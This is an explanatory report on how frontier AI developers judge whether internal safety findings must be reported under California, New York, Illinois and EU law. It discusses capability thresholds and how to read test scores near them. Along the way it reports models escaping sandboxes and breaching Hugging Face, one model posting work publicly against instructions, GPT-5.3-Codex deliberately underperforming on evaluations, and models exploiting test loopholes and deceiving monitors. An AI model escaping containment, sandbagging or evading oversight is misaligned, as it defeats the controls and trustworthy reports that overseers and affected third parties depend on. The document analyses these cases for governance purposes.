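# How AI developers judge whether an internal safety finding must be reported

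## What a developer has to decide when it finds a problem

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release, monitor them during training and use them internally. Their staff therefore learn things about a model that nobody outside yet knows, for instance that it could help someone make a biological weapon or that it has started to work around its restrictions. Such a discovery is an internal finding. It is reportable if a law, policy or agreement requires the developer to send it to a named recipient, such as a state agency. Usually the developer alone judges whether a finding is reportable, because the developer has the test results, the logs and many of the people who can interpret them.

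California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, is based on this uneven spread of knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies then check their claims. The state may soon ask companies for more. In November 2026, the Governor of California put forward recommendations that include wider incident reporting, after dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

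### Testing, safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, that train models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Safety testing mostly means setting a model tasks that would matter to an attacker. For biological weapons, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that helped to invent such policies, describes questions written with biology experts, comparisons of the model's answers with experts' answers, and trials of how much the model helps novices. For hacking, testers may ask a model to find and exploit a software flaw on its own. Such tests have become harder to trust. The *International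 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a developer may miss a dangerous ability before release.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. METR counted twelve in December 2025. Nine of them contained capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 did. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), calls this an "if-then" structure. If a model crosses the threshold, the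 developer adds safeguards and then judges whether they are good enough to justify releasing the model or continuing to train it.

Crossing a threshold changes what the developer does with the model, but it does not always oblige the developer to tell anyone. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares the safety practices of AI companies, looked for commitments to notify governments and found none from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Anthropic had promised to notify a US government entity if a model needed stronger protections than those in the second level of its safety standards. Google DeepMind wrote that it would "aim to share" information with authorities about a model that had reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

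### Three kinds of internal finding

Some findings are test results that show, or fail to rule out, a dangerous ability. Nothing has happened yet, and the concern is what someone could do with the model. In 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Test results often leave developers in this position, unable to be confident that a model is safe but without proof that it is dangerous.

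Other findings concern misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developer did not intend and would not accept. Staff may see it in training or while using the model for their own work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods and gave to some staff under monitoring. The model took unwanted actions that existing tests had not caught, including attempts to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on what it had seen, and later restored limited access.

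The remaining findings are events that have already affected someone outside the company. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox and compromised part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). That left Hugging Face with systems to repair. It had detected the intrusion itself and had announced the week before that an AI agent was responsible, but it did not know which model the agent ran on.

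The borders between these kinds are not firm. In one episode in OpenAI's account of its long-running model, the model posted its work to a public website against its instructions, so an internal problem had already left a trace outside the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a team at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission well before the break-in. A classification that was reasonable on the day of discovery can be out of date within weeks, so somebody has to be responsible for reviewing it.

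### The questions inside the judgment

A developer deciding whether to report a problem has to answer at least six questions: how bad the problem could be, how sure the developer is, whether it is new, who needs to know, by when, and who inside the company decides. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) worked through a similar set in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident calls for an international response and used them to sort ten incidents into "escalate", "alert" or "discard". Several of the criteria also apply when a company is deciding whether to make a first report to its regulator, although that is a different decision.

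Severity has to include harm that could have happened. One of the ten incidents was an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. The actual harm rated two or three on a five-point scale, but the potential harm, had someone exploited the flaw, rated four or five. Gomez and colleagues classed the case as an alert because it was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A developer that counted only actual harm would score almost every test result, and most misbehaviour inside the company, at zero. The framework calls for immediate escalation, with no requirement of harm, when a finding involves help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or loss of control by the developer.

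A developer may be unsure what a test result shows, because a model can succeed once by luck or fail because the testers did not draw out its full ability. When something has gone wrong in the world, the developer may also be unsure whether the model contributed, and Gomez and colleagues attach levels of confidence to that question. The developer has to weigh certainty together with severity. A modest chance that a model can help start an epidemic may deserve a report sooner than firm proof that it can defeat a spam filter. A reporting threshold is the level of severity and certainty, taken together, above which a developer must report. A threshold that required near-certainty would exclude the 2025 biology results described above.

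Reporting a weakness that every specialist already knows about gives the recipient little new information. But a minor event that keeps recurring may point to a cause that no single occurrence reveals, so Gomez and colleagues group incidents that share a root cause and occur within a set period, and assess them together. To do this, a developer needs a record of the small findings it did not report, so that it can recognize when one recurs.

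The time a developer has to report a problem depends on the deadline and the event that starts it. SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days from the discovery of a "critical safety incident", its term for the events they must report to the state, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The due date therefore depends on when a suspicion becomes a discovery. An engineer may notice an odd log entry on Monday, have a plausible explanation on Thursday and confirm the cause three weeks later.

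Then there is the matter of who decides. In answer to the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI described escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations, with close coordination among research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy teams. Meta's published framework has less on this point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)

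One assessment of AI developers' policies gave Meta's policy 10% for escalation procedures, because Meta set out no such procedures as such and mentioned only that senior decision-makers would be involved.

The first judgment often falls to someone more junior. Axios reports that on 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, and the on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. They may not have considered whether to report the activity. But if the first person to see a finding treats it as routine, it may never reach the lawyers and executives whose job is to consider who else should be told.

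*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers letting outside evaluators report especially serious or unresolved findings to a government body, under an agreement with the developer that sets the threshold and recipient in advance. Evaluators could then report such findings even if the company's own governance failed. The arrangement would also expose the developer to legal and reputational risk, and might make companies less willing to let evaluators in.

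### Who might receive a report

Each possible recipient needs different information. A regulator, which under SB 53 is California's Office of Emergency Services, needs to know how serious the problem is and whether the danger continues. Other developers need enough technical detail to check their own models for the same flaw. An affected third party, such as a company whose systems a model has entered, needs to know quickly what the model touched so that it can block further access and replace its passwords. Investors care about the effect on the business. The public has an interest in knowing the risks it faces, but a full public account of a dangerous ability could also instruct the people most likely to abuse it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that some disclosures about models in internal use carry risks to security, intellectual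 property and public relations, and leaves to future work which disclosures should go to the public and which to regulators.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse, and compares them as follows.

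| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a defined period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from industry to an authority | Depends on the context |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
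| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Information sharing is generally voluntary and depends on trust. The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Incident reporting is a formal notification that a particular event has met set criteria, and a law, a regulation or an agreement usually requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it.

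A developer that finds a problem may have to respond to it, share it with other developers and report it to a regulator, and doing one of these does not discharge the others. Pausing a model does not inform anyone outside the company. The Frontier Model Forum has stated that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting, so telling its other members does not notify a regulator. Mandatory incident reporting fits events better than test results, since a test can reveal a grave danger without any incident having occurred. The Forum, whose members would have to file the mandatory reports, would leave near misses and early warning signs below the formal threshold to voluntary channels, partly because it fears that broad definitions would bury the important reports.

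### Two ways to be wrong

A developer can fail to report a serious problem or report something insignificant. Failing to report a serious problem may leave a victim unaware of a break-in, other developers exposed to the same flaw, and a government without the chance to act. The failure can be deliberate concealment, or it can result from under-classification, which means giving a finding a lower severity than the evidence supports, so that no report is due. Under-classification can be an honest mistake, for example by a tired engineer.

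A needless report takes staff time and may bring the company unwelcome attention. One such report does little harm to the recipient, but a large number can make the important reports hard to find. This over-reporting can have the same result as not reporting at all, because nobody reads the report that mattered.

A pointless report is easier to discover than a missing one, because the official who receives it can see that it is pointless. When no report arrives, officials cannot tell whether the developer found nothing, misjudged what it found, or kept quiet on purpose. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how well a developer is judging its findings, unless someone can also examine a sample of those it decided not to send.

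Other industries have faced this problem for much longer, so *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical fields. Three older regimes are most relevant to the developer's decision. Under US securities law, company managers must judge whether facts that only they know are material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider them important, often while the outcome is still uncertain. Drug manufacturers must sort large numbers of possible side effects by seriousness and novelty, against fixed deadlines, before anyone can be sure the drug caused them. Aviation regulators offer leniency to airlines and staff who come forward, and so learn of mistakes and near misses they would otherwise probably miss.

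## What AI laws require developers to report

Four laws define the events that a frontier developer must report to a government. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act start on 1 January 2027, and the EU AI Act is taking effect in stages. Each law describes a class of event by what happened, what harm followed, how the model contributed and how certain the developer must be. If a finding does not match every part of that description, the developer does not have to file an incident report under that law, however worrying the finding is. Each law also sets when a report is due and who receives it.

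### California's four critical safety incidents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains four categories of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out of the company, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
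- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

Theft of a model's weights is therefore not reportable in itself under California law. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model, the developer would not have to file an incident report until someone was hurt, and by then it might be unable to tell that the stolen copy caused the injury. The law does not define loss of control, but that category also requires death or bodily injury, so it excludes incidents in which a model escapes and compromises only computers, as happened at Hugging Face in July 2026.

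The category for catastrophic risk depends on a long definition. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. The model must also contribute materially to the harm in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
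- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from combining the model with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

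Some serious events meet none of the four descriptions. Suppose a user makes a poison with a model's expert help and kills twelve people. Nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model, the model did not deceive its developer, and twelve deaths is well below the threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, the developer has no critical safety incident to report. The same is true of a $2 billion cyberattack in which a human hacker directed the model throughout.

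### Deception that injures nobody

Deception of the developer is the only category of critical safety incident that does not require anyone to have been hurt, so most internal findings either fall into this category or are not critical safety incidents.

The law does not define "deceptive techniques". A model that writes a false entry in its activity log, or disguises a forbidden command to get it past a monitoring program, would presumably qualify. A model that leaves its sandbox through a network connection someone forgot to close, and records this in logs that staff can read, has evaded a control without deceiving anyone. A model that deceives only a customer or another company's security software does not meet the description either, because the model must deceive its own developer.

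The deception must serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and staff must judge whether it does. Models often give false accounts of their own work by mistake. If a model reports that it ran a safety check when it did not, staff have to decide whether it was avoiding the check or was wrong, and the same log may support both explanations.

Developers also deliberately tempt models to misbehave. A tester might give a model a goal, let it discover that a monitoring program blocks that goal, and see whether it disables the program and lies about it. There is a good reason for the exception, because if such results counted as incidents, a developer could avoid reports by testing less. But the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". A test of hacking skill is designed to elicit hacking, so the exception should not apply if the model unexpectedly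 deceives the developer by hiding its actions from the staff who run the test. It also should not apply to deception in ordinary internal work.

The exception can exclude important findings, because a well-designed test may give the clearest evidence available that a model would deceive its developer outside a test. A developer that would rather not report a finding can also describe the test's purpose broadly afterwards so that the exception applies. A test plan dated before the run would settle most disputes about the test's purpose.

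The hardest element to judge is the material increase in catastrophic risk. The law gives no number, example or baseline for the comparison. One workable reading uses the developer's latest risk assessment as the baseline. If that assessment relied on monitoring to catch sabotage, and a model evaded the monitoring for a week, the risk is higher than the developer believed. On a narrower reading, the deception itself must make a catastrophe more likely, which hiding a shortcut in a coding task does not do.

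On either reading, the model's abilities matter as much as its behaviour. If the model could carry out a serious cyberattack or help with a weapon, the trick suggests that a safeguard the developer was counting on does not work, but the same trick shows little about catastrophic risk in a model that could do neither.

Two passages in SB 53 favour reporting in a doubtful case. The Legislature found that timely reports help the government respond to emerging advanced capabilities that may threaten the public, and it directed that the act "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". These passages help to interpret ambiguous phrases, but the act still requires that the risk be materially higher. A developer can conclude in good faith that it is not, and the state would find that conclusion hard to check because it does not have the logs.

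### The two clocks in California

Developers must report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, but the law does not define discovery. If it means the point at which the company itself concludes that every element of a reportable incident is present, a slow investigation postpones the deadline.

The developer does not need a full explanation before it reports. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. The developer may file an amended report when it learns more.

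If an incident poses imminent danger, the developer must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours, such as a police force or a public safety agency with jurisdiction. The law does not say that this notice replaces the report to the Office of Emergency Services, so it is prudent to send both. The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so a test showing that a model could help make a weapon would not trigger the deadline, even if the developer thought the danger urgent.

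### Confidential summaries of risk from internal use

A large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller frontier developer must report incidents but does not have to send these summaries.

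Developers file the summaries whether or not an incident has occurred, so the summaries can cover the near misses and dangerous abilities that the four categories leave out. Only staff with a specific need may see reports about internal use, and the assessments are exempt from California's public records law. This confidentiality should make it easier for developers to be candid.

The summaries are a weak warning system, though. A developer that assesses a dangerous model the day after sending one summary may not send the next for almost three months. The Office does not receive the underlying evidence, and the developer decides how much detail to include. A troubling observation may not appear at all if it never becomes part of a catastrophic risk assessment.

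Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. This requirement does not cover models they use only internally.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that no provision of SB 53 requires a company to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, although the law protects certain employees who report such a danger.

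### How California's definition became narrower

Some of these gaps date from the last months of the bill's passage. *SB 53* (2025), a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an earlier definition under which unauthorised access to a model's weights was reportable even if no one was injured. Loss of control was reportable if it caused financial loss or property damage. Deception that subverted the developer's controls was reportable even if it did not demonstrate a higher risk of catastrophe, unless it occurred in a test designed to elicit it. Developers would also have had to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

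According to the same committee's analysis of 11 September 2025, amendments had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm" and replaced publication of the internal-use assessments with confidential summaries. The threshold for catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50, which broadened the definition. But the definition became narrower for cyberattacks, because the July version included attacks that a model merely assisted and the final version requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight.

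The addition to the deception category probably matters most to a developer with an internal finding. Under the July text, the developer had to establish what the model did and why. The final text also requires it to estimate how much the behaviour changes the chance of a catastrophe, and competent specialists can disagree about that estimate.

SB 53 keeps the wider approach only in its employee protections, which have their own definition of a critical safety incident. That definition includes theft of model weights that causes only property damage. It helps determine which employees the law protects, but not what the company must report.

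The yearly review that SB 53 requires is unlikely by itself to widen the reporting duty again, because it covers the definitions of frontier models and developers, not the definition of a critical safety incident.

### New York and Illinois

As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same four categories as California's law, along with the same injury requirement, exception for evaluations and definition of catastrophic risk. The act's original text was broader. It defined a "safety incident" as one of several kinds of event that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so developers could have had to report near misses.

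That version was briefly law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the Governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating an amendment, which lawmakers introduced on 6 January 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

New York's reporting deadline is much stricter than California's. A developer has 72 hours to report after determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or after learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Because of the second condition, a company can't delay the deadline simply by putting off its formal decision. For imminent danger, both states set a 24-hour deadline. New York's reports go to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

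Large developers must also send this office summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, unless the office agrees to a different schedule they propose. The office may consider additional reporting requirements in its rules, so New York could require more information without a new statute.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the four categories and gives developers 72 hours to report, starting when they learn enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. They must report to both the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Here too, a developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority about an imminent danger to life. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

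The Illinois duties to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor begin a year later, in 2028. The audit covers compliance with the section on frameworks, not the separate section on incident reports. But the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must follow it. An auditor could therefore check whether staff used the company's process when they decided that an event was not reportable. Neither California nor New York requires such a check.

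Deadlines for reporting the same incident can differ by weeks. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a monitoring tool flags odd behaviour by a model. By noon on 4 March the developer has logs that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the model deceived its monitors in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. On 20 March investigators confirm it. The report would be due by noon on 7 March in New York and Illinois. In California it would be due on 19 March if the incident counts as discovered on 4 March, or on 4 April if it counts as discovered when confirmed. A developer subject to all three laws has to meet the shortest deadline, so from 2027 the 72-hour rule is likely to determine when developers report even incidents in California.

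A federal law could simplify this. All three states let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require copies of the reports when federal authorities receive them, and Illinois would accept only a federal standard that also requires independent audits. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes the tension between separate state standards and the Trump administration's push for comprehensive federal legislation. A federal statute that overrode the state laws without imposing its own reporting duty would leave developers with fewer obligations than they have now.

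### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The EU AI Act uses a different term, and sets the level of harm much lower. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
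- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death counts as a serious incident, even if the AI system caused it only indirectly. If a hospital's AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment, the system has contributed to the harm even though a human made the final decision. The harm must have occurred, so test results and near misses are not serious incidents.

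Two articles of the Act require providers to report incidents that meet this definition. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or operate critical infrastructure. They must report to the national market surveillance authority once they have established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after they become aware of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

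Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before then. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), obligations for one large group of high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws start on 2 August 2028. Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect before those dates. The amendments also made the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office will receive the serious incident reports for these systems, so a frontier developer may report to one body instead of many national ones.

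Article 55 is more important for frontier developers. It covers providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these providers must track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures. They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay", but the Act sets no number of days.

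### Staged deadlines in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets specific reporting deadlines that the Act does not. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta declined. Under the Code's commitment on serious incidents, the deadline for a first report depends on what the model led to, or what the developer suspects with reasonable likelihood it led to.

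| Outcome | First report due after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

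The developer then updates an unresolved report at least every four weeks and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The five-day category goes beyond the outcomes in Article 3(49) and covers much of what the American states leave out. A signatory whose weights are stolen must tell the AI Office within five days, while the same theft would be a critical safety incident in California only if someone was injured. The standard of certainty is also lower, because reasonable suspicion that the model caused the breach is enough.

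Signatories report findings from tests to the AI Office under a different part of the Code. When they place a model on the EU market, they submit a Safety and Security Model Report with the results of their risk assessment and their reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. They must update the report if those reasons no longer hold, and a near miss can be grounds for an update. This is closer to a duty to report findings than anything in the state laws on incidents. Its weakness is that the Act regulates companies that place models on the EU market, so it is debatable how far the Act's duties extend to a model that a developer uses only internally.

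The European Commission has published a reporting template for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and act legal notes the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. For high-risk systems, the Commission issued draft guidance and a template on Article 73 on 26 September 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticised undefined and vague terms in the definition of a serious incident, which the draft tries to clarify. The consultation closed on 7 November 2025, and Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*). It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted a final version, so providers should treat the draft only as an indication of the Commission's thinking.

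### Findings, near misses and harms compared

The table compares what each law requires for a dangerous test result, a near miss and an actual harm. The entries for New York and Illinois apply from 1 January 2027.

| Law | Dangerous test result | Near miss | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No incident report. Large developers send confidential summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months | Only if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit this. Report within 15 days | Death or injury from weight theft or loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk. Report within 15 days |
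| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, but the state must agree to any other schedule | Same condition as in California. Report within 72 hours | Same harms as in California. Report within 72 hours |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | As in California | Same condition as in California. Report within 72 hours | Same harms as in California. Report within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | No incident report. Signatories include results in the Model Report for the AI Office | No incident report, unless there was a serious cybersecurity breach. May require an updated Model Report | Yes, including harm to one person. First report within 2 to 15 days |
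| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | No | No | Yes, including harm to one person. Report within 2 to 15 days |

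## When a test result counts as a dangerous capability

Under the four laws, a dangerous test result does not by itself require an incident report. The developer's next steps depend largely on whether it concludes that the model has crossed a capability threshold in its own safety framework. That conclusion can also affect what the company publishes and whether it informs a government. No single test can establish that a model has crossed a threshold, so staff infer it from scores on substitute tasks. In February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* still listed how to determine this as an open question.

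### From threshold wording to a decision

Developers start with the wording of the threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" capability in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal.

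Neither definition contains a number. Other companies also use words that need interpreting. The Anthropic threshold that METR quotes, for example, concerns models that "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make weapons. xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely more on benchmark scores. Scores are easier to apply, but they measure performance on a test, and companies are worried about what happens outside it.

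The next step is to choose tests that can stand in for the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how the company did this for a coding model that it released on 5 February 2026. (A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.) OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills, so it matched a test to each skill:

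- For finding and exploiting flaws, it used professional-level "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string.
- For consistency, it used CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications.
- For running an attack from start to finish, it used its own Cyber Range, a set of emulated networks that take many steps to break into.

OpenAI sets an indicative threshold for such tests in advance, which is a level of performance that suggests a model may have reached the capability. The puzzles test only isolated skills, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and no defenders watch the Cyber Range networks for intruders. OpenAI therefore treated success on all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

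Staff then have to allow for capabilities the tests missed. An attacker with more time, better prompts or better tools may get more from a model than the testers did, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on capability. It tests versions of the model that rarely refuse, gives them the best tools it has, and counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. On one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or deliberately limited its answer 30% of the time, which made it look less capable than it was.

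A model may also underperform on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI's policy is to find a testing method that overcomes the problem or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability, which requires judgement about how far to raise the estimate.

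Experts also have to reconcile conflicting results. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in both cybersecurity and biology, though its test results were mixed in each. The model passed all three of OpenAI's cyber tests and averaged an 86% success rate on network attack challenges from Irregular, an outside security lab. But it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, another test Irregular ran, which requires planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. In biology, it beat the median expert's 22.1% on a virology test but fell short of the median expert's 42% on a test of laboratory protocols.

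The last step is a decision by the company's leadership. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The leadership appoints the group's members. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research, but it only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The group may seek outside opinions, but nobody outside the company has a vote. The framework sets no deadline for reaching a decision after a worrying score.

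### Why a score near the line is ambiguous

Suppose a developer sets its line at 50% and a model completes 12 of 20 tasks, or 60%. The score is above the line, but 20 tasks are a small sample of what an attacker might try. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result, runs from 39% to 78%. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would complete 12 or more tasks about one time in four. A score below the line can be just as unclear: if the model completed 8 of 20, the interval would run from 22% to 61%, and the developer could not conclude that the true rate was under 50%. With 120 successes in 200 tasks, the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%, all of it above the line.

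Developers make decisions on samples this small. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 Cyber Range scenarios, and its predecessor GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8. By the same method, the intervals are 55% to 93% for the newer model and 30% to 75% for the older one. The newer model is probably more capable, since it passed five scenarios that the older one failed and failed only one that the older one passed. But the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The intervals are also valid only if the scenarios are a random sample of real attacks, which they are not, because OpenAI designed them.

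The scoring rule also affects the result. A model passes a Cyber Range scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so a model that succeeds on only 5% of attempts would pass more than half the time. This rule suits measuring the danger from an attacker who can keep trying, but it overstates the danger if the first failure would alert the defenders. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI wanted to measure consistency, so it used the success rate for single attempts, which was 90% for the newer model and 87% for the older one.

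More tasks would reduce the role of luck, but staff would still have to interpret what the model did. In two Cyber Range scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex found secrets that a logging service had exposed by mistake and used them to bypass the intended problem. A tester could treat this as a fault in the test or as evidence of skill, since real attackers look for such mistakes. After OpenAI fixed the fault, the model solved one scenario in the intended way and failed the other.

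Waiting for a statistically significant score would be a mistake when the danger is severe, and US securities law does not make statistical significance a condition of disclosure. The developer has to decide what to do while the evidence is still compatible with the model either having the dangerous capability or lacking it.

### "Shown to have crossed" and "cannot be ruled out"

A developer can require evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, or it can act as soon as it cannot rule this out. OpenAI applied the more cautious standard to GPT-5.3-Codex. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High capability level in cybersecurity, but the model had passed every test that might have ruled this out, so OpenAI applied the safeguards for that level. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI ruled out High based on tests that included 20 of its own past research and engineering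 problems.

Astra, a later model, first met the cautious standard and then the stricter one. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still unreleased. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet tighter security controls.

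OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) states that Astra meets the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. It might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws.

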